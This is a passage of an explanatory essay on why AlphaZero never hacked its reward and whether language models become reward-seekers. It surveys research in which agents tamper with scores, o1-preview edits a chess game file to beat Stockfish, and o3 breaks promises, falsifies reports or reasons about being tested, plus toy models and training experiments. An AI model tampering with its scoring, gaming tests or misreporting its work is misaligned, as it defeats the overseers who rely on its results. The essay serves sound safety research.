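The program was a planner, like AlphaZero, and had no concept of reward. The simulator made the difference. An emulator copies the entire console, including the pause button, so the search could compare pausing the game with other plans. AlphaZero's nearest equivalent was to stall until a game reached the length limit, but an opponent would usually win before then.

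Murphy's measure of progress was also only a guess at what the human wanted, so both conditions failed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, describes a case in which the reward was probably sound. In 1997, students in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to compete at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One program evolved its player, and its encoding of moves could represent squares extremely far away.

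Evolution produced programs that won many games by immediately playing a move on a very distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their representation of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. The programs were scored on winning, which was also the task, just as in AlphaZero's chess. But a legal move in this game could crash the opponent's program, whereas AlphaZero had a fixed list of outputs, none of which referred to a square off the board.

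The evolved player did not need to know anything about memory or forfeits, because selection kept whatever won, and a distant move won. The player was a student project from 1997, so it shows that a program can disrupt the software around a game without a huge amount of training or an advanced understanding of the world.

Researchers have also deliberately built small worlds in which an agent can interfere with the signal that determines its reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, includes a garden where an agent moves from square to square watering tomatoes, which dry out at random. The reward depends on how many tomatoes appear to be watered. One square holds a bucket, and when the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered to it. Two standard reinforcement learning agents learned to collect reward this way and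 neglected the tomatoes.

Suppose there are ten tomatoes, each worth 1 per turn while it appears watered, and an agent can keep seven of them watered on average. If each turn counts for 99% as much as the one before it, watering forever is worth 7 / (1 − 0.99) = 700. Standing in the bucket forever, where all ten appear watered, is worth 1,000. If the bucket is five turns away and the agent gets no reward on the way, going there is worth 0.99⁵ × 1,000, or about 951. It would still be worth more than watering if the bucket were 35 turns away. The agent only has to step on the bucket square often enough during training to learn its value, and in a small garden it soon does.

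These agents are real examples of the hypothetical agent that accidentally finds a way to tamper with its score and keeps using it. They nearly meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, but they don't meet the other two definitions of a reward-seeker.

### Language models against a chess engine

The closest comparison to AlphaZero uses the same game, chess, and the same opponent, Stockfish. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research (2025) told language models to win against Stockfish. The models could run commands as well as submit moves, and the files that tracked the game were in the same computer environment. Stockfish was far too strong for any of them to beat by ordinary play.

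OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by means other than normal play in 37% of its games. It succeeded in 6%, by changing the stored position to a losing one for Stockfish. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

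In one attempt, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It understood that changing the file that represented the game would change the result, and it had not practised this in thousands of earlier games. In the tic-tac-toe competition, by contrast, evolution found a crash by trial and error.

The experiment involved no training, so there was no reward to seek or hack. Some models followed the wording of their instruction at the expense of its obvious meaning. A model might do this because it aims to finish whatever task it is given, or because it expects a grader to check only the final result. Højmark and colleagues told these motives apart by varying what models believed about a grader, which Bondarenko and colleagues did not do.

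### How far the comparison holds

These systems differ from AlphaZero in many ways besides the two in the table. The boat had no opponent that could punish it, the Q*bert agent was trained with an evolution strategy, and o1-preview was trained on much of the internet. The language models also had a reason to cheat that AlphaZero lacked, because they could not beat Stockfish at chess and AlphaZero could. A language model that played as well as AlphaZero might have left the files alone, and AlphaZero might have seemed less well behaved if it had been losing.

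These examples are also a selective sample. People tell the story of the boat in the lagoon because it is surprising, and they rarely collect examples of flawed rewards that did no harm. The Q*bert paper is unusual because readers can count the attempts. Its main comparison covered eight Atari games with three runs of the evolution strategy on each, and the million-point bug apparently turned up in only one of the 24 runs. So the table can show that failures happen when a condition is missing, but not how often.

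For condition 2, some comparisons change the reward and hold nearly everything else fixed. In StarCraft II, agents trained on either Blizzard's score or the result of the game, and only the score gave them a reason to pass up a win. The version of Leela Zero that trained on points instead of wins, described in the section on tree search, threw away won positions to enlarge its margin. In both cases, changing the reward produced the kind of play that the new reward favored. I would expect AlphaZero to respond the same way, for example by collecting pieces if it were rewarded for captures in chess.

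Condition 3 has weaker support from real games, but its logic is simpler. An agent can't tamper with its scoring if none of its actions can reach it, whatever its goals. Access alone isn't enough to produce tampering, however. In the Stockfish experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same access as o1-preview but used it only when prompted. Differences in training or ability must explain why the models behaved differently.

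The table shows what the agents did, but gives much less information about why they did it. Reward hacking was possible in every cell except the top left, often with very little training. No agent in these cases clearly acted on a belief about what would be rewarded. The boat, the Q*bert player and the hide-and-seek teams could have behaved as they did without such a belief. Only one system could have had one, and nobody measured whether it did. The two conditions are therefore a good explanation of why AlphaZero did not hack its reward, but these cases don't show whether the conditions also kept it from becoming a reward-seeker.

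## Whether more training on one game would ever favour reward-seeking

AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no way to change how they were scored, which is enough to explain why they never tampered with their scoring. This doesn't show how training affected their motives, or whether training them a hundred times longer would have made them care about reward. That depends on what a reward update strengthens, and on whether caring about reward would ever help an agent win.

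### What a reward reinforces

*Reward is not the optimization target* suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something an agent must enjoy. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network while it is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button changes its network, and it could press the button itself. Turner argues that the prospect of another update gives it no reason to do so, because its training has never strengthened a thought about the button.

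Turner accepts that an agent can become a reward optimizer, most directly if it already makes some decisions because of reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward strengthens that thought along with the others that led to the bite. Whether an agent becomes a reward optimizer therefore depends a lot on which thoughts it has early in training. If a robot learns to put rubbish away in a blue room, Turner sees no more reason for it to start with the thought "putting rubbish away leads to reward" than with "putting rubbish away leads to the wall being blue".

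Turner gives two replies to the objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. The first is that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that humans care mainly about passing on their genes, since evolution selected them for that. The second is the argument about the red object, described in the first section. It applies directly to AlphaZero's chess training, where every win came with a checkmate or a resignation, a position that the rules or the network scored as won, and a +1. An agent would have earned the same reward whichever of these it cared about.

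Textbooks also contain theorems that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that the theorems assume very thorough exploration, and that a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. If the theorems applied to people, their own learning would force them to travel across the world to take cocaine. This answer is weaker for board games, where a terrible move only loses a practice game. But a chess program that converged on the highest reward would play perfect chess, and the theorems don't establish what its motive would be.

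Turner also argues that an agent that already cares about putting rubbish away, and understands its training, would avoid the reward button because pressing it might change what the agent cares about. None of the three game-playing agents could have protected its goals this way, because none understood its training.

### Christiano's condition

In the comments on Turner's essay, Christiano agreed that policies learned by reinforcement learning probably aren't purely optimizing anything. But he expected training to favour reward-seeking in a system that understands the world well, unless reward and task match perfectly in practice.

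Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 tasks, and the automatic tests for ten of them contain a mistake. An agent that always writes correct code earns 990 points. An agent that works out what the tests will accept earns 1,000. It can do this without breaking into the scoring system, because the faulty tests are part of its ordinary work. On each of those ten tasks, training slightly favours the second agent.

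Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If doing the task and getting reward coincide in an agent's first training examples, the agent may come to want to do the task, to get reward, or both. If it wants to do the task and is by then capable enough to control its own situation, it might avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, added that an agent could learn goals other than reward before training converges, even if it never deliberately avoids any experiences.

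Finnveden found this plausible if reward and task differ only in rare, extreme situations, such as an AI seizing control of its reward. An agent can avoid those situations, but not small differences that occur throughout its training, such as those in human ratings. Byrnes conceded the point "other things equal", but noted that other parts of training, such as penalties that keep a network simple, can favour one policy even if another consistently earns slightly more reward.

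Chess has neither kind of deviation, which makes it the one kind of case that Christiano set aside. Neither his argument nor Turner's gives a reason to expect training on chess to favour a program that aims for reward over one that aims to win. Both arguments predict what DeepMind observed, so AlphaZero's record isn't evidence for one over the other.

OpenAI Five is a harder case, because its shaped reward differed slightly from winning throughout every game, much as Finnveden describes. But its rewards hardly changed from game to game, so training could build them into the weights (see the section on tree search). A human rater's preferences are more complicated and differ from one answer to the next, so thinking about the rater each time helps. A flawed reward can therefore push an agent away from the task without teaching it to think about reward, which training would favour only if thinking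 about the scorer worked better than habit.

### What a game-playing network has to work with

Christiano's argument is about systems that understand the world well, and Carlsmith's definition of a reward-seeker requires situational awareness. The game-playing agents had neither, and longer training probably could not have produced either.

A trained network is a fixed function of its inputs. Suppose a bug in the scoring code recorded the loser as the winner on Tuesdays. A reward-seeker that knew the day of the week would lose on purpose on Tuesdays and could earn +1 every day. AlphaZero's input consists of the board, the recent moves and a few counters, none of which indicates the day. However long it trained, it could learn only one way of playing for the whole week. The average reward for a win would be 6/7 − 1/7 = 5/7, so it would keep playing to win.

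A larger network or a longer run could find a better function of the same inputs, but couldn't add the day of the week to them. Adding the day would not be enough to produce a reward-seeker. The network would learn "on Tuesdays, get checkmated" the same way it learned to castle, without learning why this works. *Chess bots do not have goals* makes the related point that a chess bot doesn't react to an opponent's illegal move by insisting that it has won or by making illegal moves of its own.

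Before any chess training, a language model has already been trained on text about chess, computers, reinforcement learning and people who cheat. It can also write any text, while AlphaZero can only choose from 4,672 moves. If a developer trained the language model to win at chess, the idea that something scores its games would be available to it from the first game. The relevant difference from AlphaZero would be this earlier knowledge and wider range of outputs, rather than the amount of training.

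The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects powerful models trained on human feedback to play "the training game", which means doing whatever earns reward, including manipulating the people who give it. In *Appendices*, published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra wrote that the models of the time had too little creativity and situational awareness to do this, so researchers could learn little about later models by experimenting on them. Cotra compares this to aliens who learn that a human spaceship will arrive in ten years and experiment on mice to find out whether humans are dangerous. Cotra calls the analogy deliberately extreme, but it fits the game-playing agents better than the language models Cotra was writing about.

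This makes Cotra's view hard to refute, which is a fair criticism, but Cotra does describe evidence that would count against it. Researchers would have to show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. They would have to make many successful predictions of this kind in different domains. AlphaZero provides no such evidence, because nobody predicted that it would learn a particular goal other than reward and then confirmed the prediction.

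Current language models are more aware of their situation than AlphaZero was. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples. Recognizing a safety test differs from pursuing reward, but it requires a kind of self-knowledge that AlphaZero had no way to acquire.

### Which motives earn the most reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, tries to bring the two sides into one framework. It describes an AI in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result X.

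To judge a motivation, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects and ask how far pursuing X would lead to more influence. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings. They find three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or something else closely tied to gaining influence. Reward-seekers belong here.
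- **Schemers** want something far in the future, such as power, and earn reward so that training leaves them in a position to get it.
- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing the tests and pleasing the reward model, which together earn as much as the other two.

The list omits the motive the developers intended. An agent that only wants to write correct code loses a few points if some tests are faulty. Chess has no faulty tests, so an agent that wants to win scores as well as an agent with any of the three listed motives.

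When several motives earn the same reward, factors other than reward determine which one a model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris call these factors "implicit priors". They compare this to Bayesian inference, in which evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. A motive may be favoured because it is simpler to represent, quicker to act on, or already present from imitating human text.

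For a chess network, most of these considerations seem to count against reward-seeking. AlphaZero did not begin by imitating text in which people talk about rewards. A player that chooses winning moves because winning earns reward takes an extra reasoning step and finds no better moves than one that simply tries to win. A general interest in reward could be a compact way to handle thousands of unrelated tasks because it would replace many separate motives, but a network trained on a single game needs only the motive to win.

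The essay gives a reason why broader training might be different. Narrow motives do badly in an unfamiliar environment because the agent has not yet developed any that suit that environment. If the agent can still work out what would earn reward there, training strengthens the general motive of seeking reward. Similarly, when language models learn from text, training strengthens a general rule more than a memorized sentence because the rule gets used more often. A chess program never enters an unfamiliar environment in this sense. Mallen and Shlegeris add that even a language model's training may be narrow enough for a kludge to suffice, if its developers use only a handful of reward functions.

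### A model with two skills

*Physics of RL* turns the argument into equations. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward is

p · s_r + (1 − p) · s_l

where p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, s_r is its average reward when it does, and s_l is its average reward when it relies on "local" skill, meaning habits and knowledge specific to the task. If p is 1%, s_r is 0.6 and s_l is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.501.

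Training changes all three numbers. Each skill improves faster the more often the agent uses it, and either can eventually reach the maximum reward. According to the post, reasoning about reward can win in two ways when there is a single task. It can start with an advantage, as long as local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or it can start level and improve fast enough to pull ahead.

In chess, s_r seems unlikely to start higher than s_l or to grow faster, because a player that reasons about reward still needs all the chess knowledge that any other player needs. Knowing that checkmate earns +1 doesn't help it find a checkmate.

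A simplified version, which is not the post's own, shows how much the length of training matters. Ignore how the skills develop, treat the gap s_r − s_l as given, and let p change according to

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s_r − s_l)

Biologists use the same equation for the spread of an advantageous gene. It is simpler in terms of the log-odds of p, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. The log-odds rise at a rate equal to the gap, so their total change is the gap added up over all of training.

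Suppose an agent reasons about reward in one attempt out of a million, so the log-odds of it doing so are −13.8. If the gap stays at 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.1 per unit of time and reach zero after 138 units. If the gap is zero, the log-odds don't change.

Now suppose the gap starts at 0.1 but shrinks by about 5% per unit of time as local skill catches up, so that it equals 0.1 × e^(−0.05t) at time t. Over an infinitely long run, the gap adds up to 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, so the log-odds rise from −13.8 but never exceed −11.8.

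| Gap between the skills | Training time | Rise in log-odds | Final p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Any | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1, shrinking | Unlimited | 2 | about 7 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1, constant | 138 units | 13.8 | 50% |
| 0.001, constant | 13,800 units | 13.8 | 50% |

With the shrinking gap, 95% of the rise in log-odds happens in the first 60 units. If the original run lasted that long, a run a hundred times as long would add only 0.1 to the log-odds. The bottom row is Finnveden's case, in which a small mismatch never goes away. It takes a hundred times as long as the larger gap, but eventually has the same effect.

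In this model, Turner and Christiano are addressing different terms. Turner's doubt is mostly about p, since training can't strengthen reasoning that never occurs. Christiano claims that the gap persists if the reward is imperfect and the agent understands how. More compute favours reward-seeking only if p starts above zero and the gap lasts. AlphaZero probably met neither condition. One in a million was a generous guess for a network with no concept of reward, and if p starts at exactly zero, it stays there however large the gap is.

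The model also applies to the objection, raised in the section on training, that reward-seeking might appear only close to perfect play. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that self-play can leave a strong program far from perfect play. But a player that reasoned about reward would miss the ring for the same reason as any other player, because it had not learned to read that position, so the distance from perfect play is not a gap between the two skills. As both skills approach perfect play, the gap between them has to close. If reasoning about reward uses some of the network's capacity, the gap may even be slightly negative. At a gap of −0.001, every thousand units of extra training would cut p by nearly two thirds.

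### When the starting point decides

The simplified equation makes two things look easier than they are. It treats rare reasoning kindly, and it suggests that a zero gap leaves everything unchanged. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from an AI safety research group, uses an equation closer to real training. Each option has a score, and the scores determine the probabilities, as in the noughts-and-crosses example. On average, an update changes an option's score by

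probability of the option × (its reward − the current average reward)

The first factor is there because an agent has to try an option before it can learn from the result, so rare options grow very slowly. Under the simplified equation, an agent that starts out choosing an option one time in a million takes three times as long to reach 50% as an agent that starts at one in a hundred. Under this equation, with a constant gap and only two options, it takes about 9,000 times as long.

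The same factor produces what Geodesic calls rich-get-richer dynamics. Suppose an agent at first fails in 90% of its attempts, succeeds by trying to win in 8%, and succeeds by trying to get reward in 2%. Both kinds of success earn the same reward. Each gains at the expense of failure, but trying to win occurs more often, so its score rises faster. By the time failures have fallen to 10%, trying to win accounts for about 87% of attempts and trying to get reward for about 3%. The ratio between them has grown from 4:1 to about 27:1.

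Geodesic proves that if training follows the average update exactly, whichever of two equally good options starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead. Real training uses random samples, and the simulations show that chance in the first few steps can then determine which option wins. Reasoning about reward would have been very rare, if present at all, in an agent like AlphaZero, so longer training on an exact reward should make it rarer still.

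The post also simulates two motives that look alike in training, an "aligned" pattern and a "misaligned" one. They complete the training task equally often but behave differently elsewhere. Runs that begin with different mixtures of the two have identical training curves, so only tests outside training can show which one took over. This is the identification problem again, but here the starting mixture largely determines the outcome.

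The result is different when rewards are unequal. In another simulation, an agent can attempt a task honestly and earn 0.8 on average, because some tasks are too hard for it, or use a trick that always earns 1. If the trick is rare at first, the agent learns to work honestly and appears to settle there, but with enough further training it switches to the trick. When training follows the average update exactly, the agent always switches eventually, however rare the trick was at first. So if an alternative with higher reward existed, a long and apparently stable record of honest work would give little assurance that it would continue. Chess played through a fixed list of moves has no such alternative. An undiscovered bug in Dota 2 might be one, but the hide-and-seek seekers showed that agents can learn to exploit such a bug without thinking about reward.

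### One game or many

Training on more tasks can make reasoning about reward common when training longer on one task can't. In the simplified equation with the shrinking gap, one task raises the log-odds of this reasoning by at most 2. Suppose an agent trains on seven such tasks, and that reasoning about reward transfers fully, so that whatever strengthens it on one task strengthens it equally on all the others. Together, the tasks can then raise the log-odds by up to 14, from −13.8 to just above zero. At that upper limit, the agent reasons about reward in slightly more than half of its attempts, compared with fewer than one in a hundred thousand if it had trained on any of the tasks alone.

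The result depends heavily on how much transfers between tasks. If only a tenth of each task's effect transfers to the others, the agent needs 61 tasks instead of seven, and if nothing transfers, no number of tasks is enough.

*Physics of RL* reaches the same qualitative conclusion with its full equations. When all tasks are alike, training on more of them works like training on a single task with faster learning. If reasoning about reward transfers well between tasks and local skill doesn't, adding tasks eventually makes the agent seek reward. The post calls the number of tasks required the critical diversity and plots it against the initial probability of reasoning about reward. The plot is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so making such reasoning ten times rarer multiplies the number of tasks needed by a roughly fixed factor. In the simplified equation, the same change adds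 only one or two tasks. The pattern persisted in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty, speed of learning and similarity to one another.

Cotra gives a less formal version in the Cold Takes appendices. An agent trained on a narrow range of tasks loses little by following simple rules that worked before, and developers might be able to choose the tasks so that an honest rule always earns the most reward. When the tasks are very varied, asking "how can I maximize reward in this episode?" probably works better than any such rule, and its advantage grows with the number of unfamiliar situations.

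Diverse training also removes some of the other things that accompany reward. Cotra mentions an agent that learned to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow during training, and when the agent later had to choose between gems and yellow objects, it went for the yellow objects. Training with gems of many colours would probably have prevented this. Similarly, an agent trained only on chess can care about checkmate, but that isn't enough for an agent that is also trained to write code and answer medical questions. Reward and doing what the instructions ask are both present in every task, so if graders always rewarded exactly what the instructions asked, diversity alone would not favour one over the other.

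Turner had already granted part of this in the original essay. If an agent's training is broad, tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets could both strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task-specific habit is strengthened only by its own task. Turner added that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. The essay also says that starting from a pretrained language model changes which computations training can strengthen, and that Turner had not yet analysed this.

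### How far to trust the toy models

*Physics of RL* lists several of its own assumptions as unrealistic. It treats every attempt as reasoning about either reward or the task, although an agent might think about reward for one sentence and about the task for the next ten. It adds up the effects of transfer between tasks as if they never interfered with each other. It also assumes that when an agent improves at a task without reasoning about reward, it gets no better at that task when it does reason about reward. In practice, an agent that learns to program will program better whatever its motive. The post notes that allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach, because a reward-seeking agent could use skills already learned on the task instead of relearning them.

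A commenter pointed out that the model doesn't account for any time or network space that reasoning about reward takes up. If that reasoning does take up time or space, and still relies on local skill to perform the task, training should favour more local skill instead. This objection is strongest for a single game, where local skill is enough. It is weaker for an agent that keeps meeting new tasks, because a general habit of working out what the grader rewards might save it from learning each task from scratch. The same commenter doubted that generality distinguishes reward-seeking from other skills, since arithmetic is also useful in many tasks.

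The evidence from language models is mixed so far. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during o3's training, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Neither study directly tests the claim about diversity, which would require changing the number of tasks while holding the rest of the training fixed.

*Physics of RL* proposes doing this with small language models. Researchers would fine-tune a model to reason about reward fairly often, and would choose tasks where this gives it an advantage. They would train it on each task separately to measure how its skills and reasoning transfer. Then they would train it on several tasks at once and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting point, as the paper's model predicts.

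Some of the measuring tools now exist. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports checking it on several training set-ups. Researchers still have to recognize a trait before they can measure how often it occurs. They can search a language model's reasoning for mentions of a grader, but AlphaZero produces no written reasoning.

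## What happened when language models were trained hard on many tasks

If intense training is harmless in general, it should stay harmless when the reward only roughly matches the task and the agent can sometimes access its own scoring. Large language models often train under those conditions. OpenAI's o3 first learned from human text what graders and rewards are, then trained on many kinds of problems with graders that could make mistakes. Højmark and colleagues used the snapshots and the belief-changing method introduced earlier to measure whether o3 became more reward-seeking during this training.

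### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Putting a new belief about the grader in the prompt might make a model suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore finetuned the model (trained it a little further) on invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treated the belief as established fact.

The researchers first tried instilling one belief at a time, but this failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which EU law required list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and started writing comprehensions. A model might likewise infer what users want from a grader's preferences, and follow the grader only to serve the users. The final method therefore sets the grader's preferences against another party's.

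1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences in the prompt.
4. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy writes comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does.

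If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both rates would rise and the gap would stay the same.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law in place of the users, and with two other style choices (quotation marks and error handling). None of the styles affects whether the code is correct. For each party, about 4,600 documents described what it wanted or required but never how AI models responded, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

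To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. The gap between grader and users was 81 points for the version trained to please the grader. The method did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other evaluations. The researchers think this version had learned its role poorly.

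### The trend during o3's training

The o3 snapshots came from four stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies of each snapshot to cover every combination of party pair, style and direction. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten set the coding task in an ethical conflict, such as an opportunity to disable a monitor, but they scored only the code's style.

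Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour against each of the other parties grew from the first snapshot to the last. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap grew between those two snapshots.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to keep | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
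| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Multi-step programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The trend is strong on average but uneven. On the ten evaluations with ethical conflicts, 20 of the 30 probabilities were above 0.95. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that o3 did not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

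Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needs administrator rights to finish a coding task, and a supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use a certain editing tool, which the task also requires. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise and the gap in log-odds calculated from these rates.

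| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed it much more, and it then kept its promise 91% of the time. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its starting rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both sets discuss honesty at length. Since this drop affects both copies, the gap between them is more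 informative than either rate alone.

### Doubts about the measurement

Later snapshots might show larger gaps because they remember the documents better. When Højmark and colleagues asked directly, every snapshot recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, but later snapshots mentioned it more often while coding. The researchers recalculated the trend using only answers whose written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the probability of a rise stayed at 0.997 or higher for all three parties. However, on the ten added evaluations, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest snapshot's answers.

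They also considered whether later snapshots might simply think more about software engineering, a subject more closely related to graders than to users or company leaders. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not run this test.

The rise disappeared when Højmark and colleagues put the same conflict in the prompt's system or developer message, where operators normally put instructions. The early snapshot then followed the grader more than the late one did. They attribute this to the late snapshot's greater tendency to reason about being tested. This is plausible, and in some transcripts a model does call the stated grader preference a trap. But they argue against the prompt method partly because it doesn't show the rise they expected, and they adjusted the document method extensively before it gave reliable results.

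A replication by another group, with the recipe fixed in advance, would therefore be valuable. The attempt on Olmo 3, mentioned in the previous section, did not find the effect, but this is hard to interpret. Either the model doesn't seek reward or the documents did not have their intended effect. The o3 result comes from one training run of one model, on mostly short tasks.

### After training that rewarded cheating

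Redwood Research had separately trained two open models on coding tasks where they could pass the tests by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues measured these models and their original versions with the same documents. The average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had responded more strongly to the training.

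The documents never mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b had probably learned something broader than that one trick. But the cheating models had more reinforcement learning than the originals, and that training also rewarded cheating. Separating these effects would require giving a third copy the same amount of training with tests it could not edit.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, studied the same o3 run by reading what the model wrote before it acted. They looked for "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. For example, a model asked to fix a program may speculate about hidden tests that will run after it submits. A model can metagame without seeking reward, because it can think about its grader and then ignore it.

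Metagaming increased during the run on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. Explicit statements that a scenario was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. On a log-falsification test, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. Newer models have shown the same trend during training.

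Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments during this period, which complicates the idea that o3 learned to think about graders by cheating them. Perhaps thinking about a grader can increase reward even when the model can't cheat, since guessing what hidden tests will check can also help it write correct code. In the previous section's terms, reasoning about reward may have worked slightly better than habit on many tasks the model solved without cheating.

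OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it, with very different effects from one test to another.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Scoring badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |

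Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means that o3 stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Metagaming is rare in everyday use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

Researchers disagree about how much the transcripts reveal. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a sceptical forum post, doubts that the published examples show metagaming at all. Much of the reasoning is garbled, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya concede that they can't tell from it why the model misbehaved. The belief-changing experiments are stronger evidence on this point because they count actions.

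### Loopholes planted on purpose

Other researchers have built flawed training environments to see what models learn from them. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research and colleagues trained a range of language models in four such environments, called "vulnerability games". IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the games.

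| Game | Loophole | What models learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional compliance | Test-like prompts differ in style from ordinary ones | To behave safely only when a prompt looks like a test |
| Audited self-grading | The model reports whether its answer is right, and audits are rare | To claim to be right regardless |
| Proxy metric | The score for a summary measures overlapping words | To copy text that raises the overlap |
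| Reward tampering | The model can edit a field that contains its score | To change the score |

A made-up example shows why rare audits encourage lying. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for claiming to be right, but −1 if an audit exposes the claim as false. Admitting a mistake gets 0. If audits happen with probability a, the average reward for a false claim is (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a. With audits 10% of the time, that is 0.8, and lying earns more than admitting the mistake until audits reach 50%.

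In the self-grading and conditional-compliance games, models found the exploit by chance, and training then amplified it. In the summary game, the copying earned reward from the start. Ordinary performance scores sometimes held steady or improved while a model learned to cheat, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the cheating.

IBM Research calls the exploits broadly generalizable, but the abstract of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that they transfer in "structured but limited ways". The difference matters because an exploit that transfers only to similar games looks more like a learned trick than a general interest in reward.

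The games show that language models readily exploit a reward that doesn't match the task or a score they can edit, as the boat and the tomato-watering agents did. The games don't explain why, because a model with only a habit of editing the score field would behave the same way.

### Turner's reply

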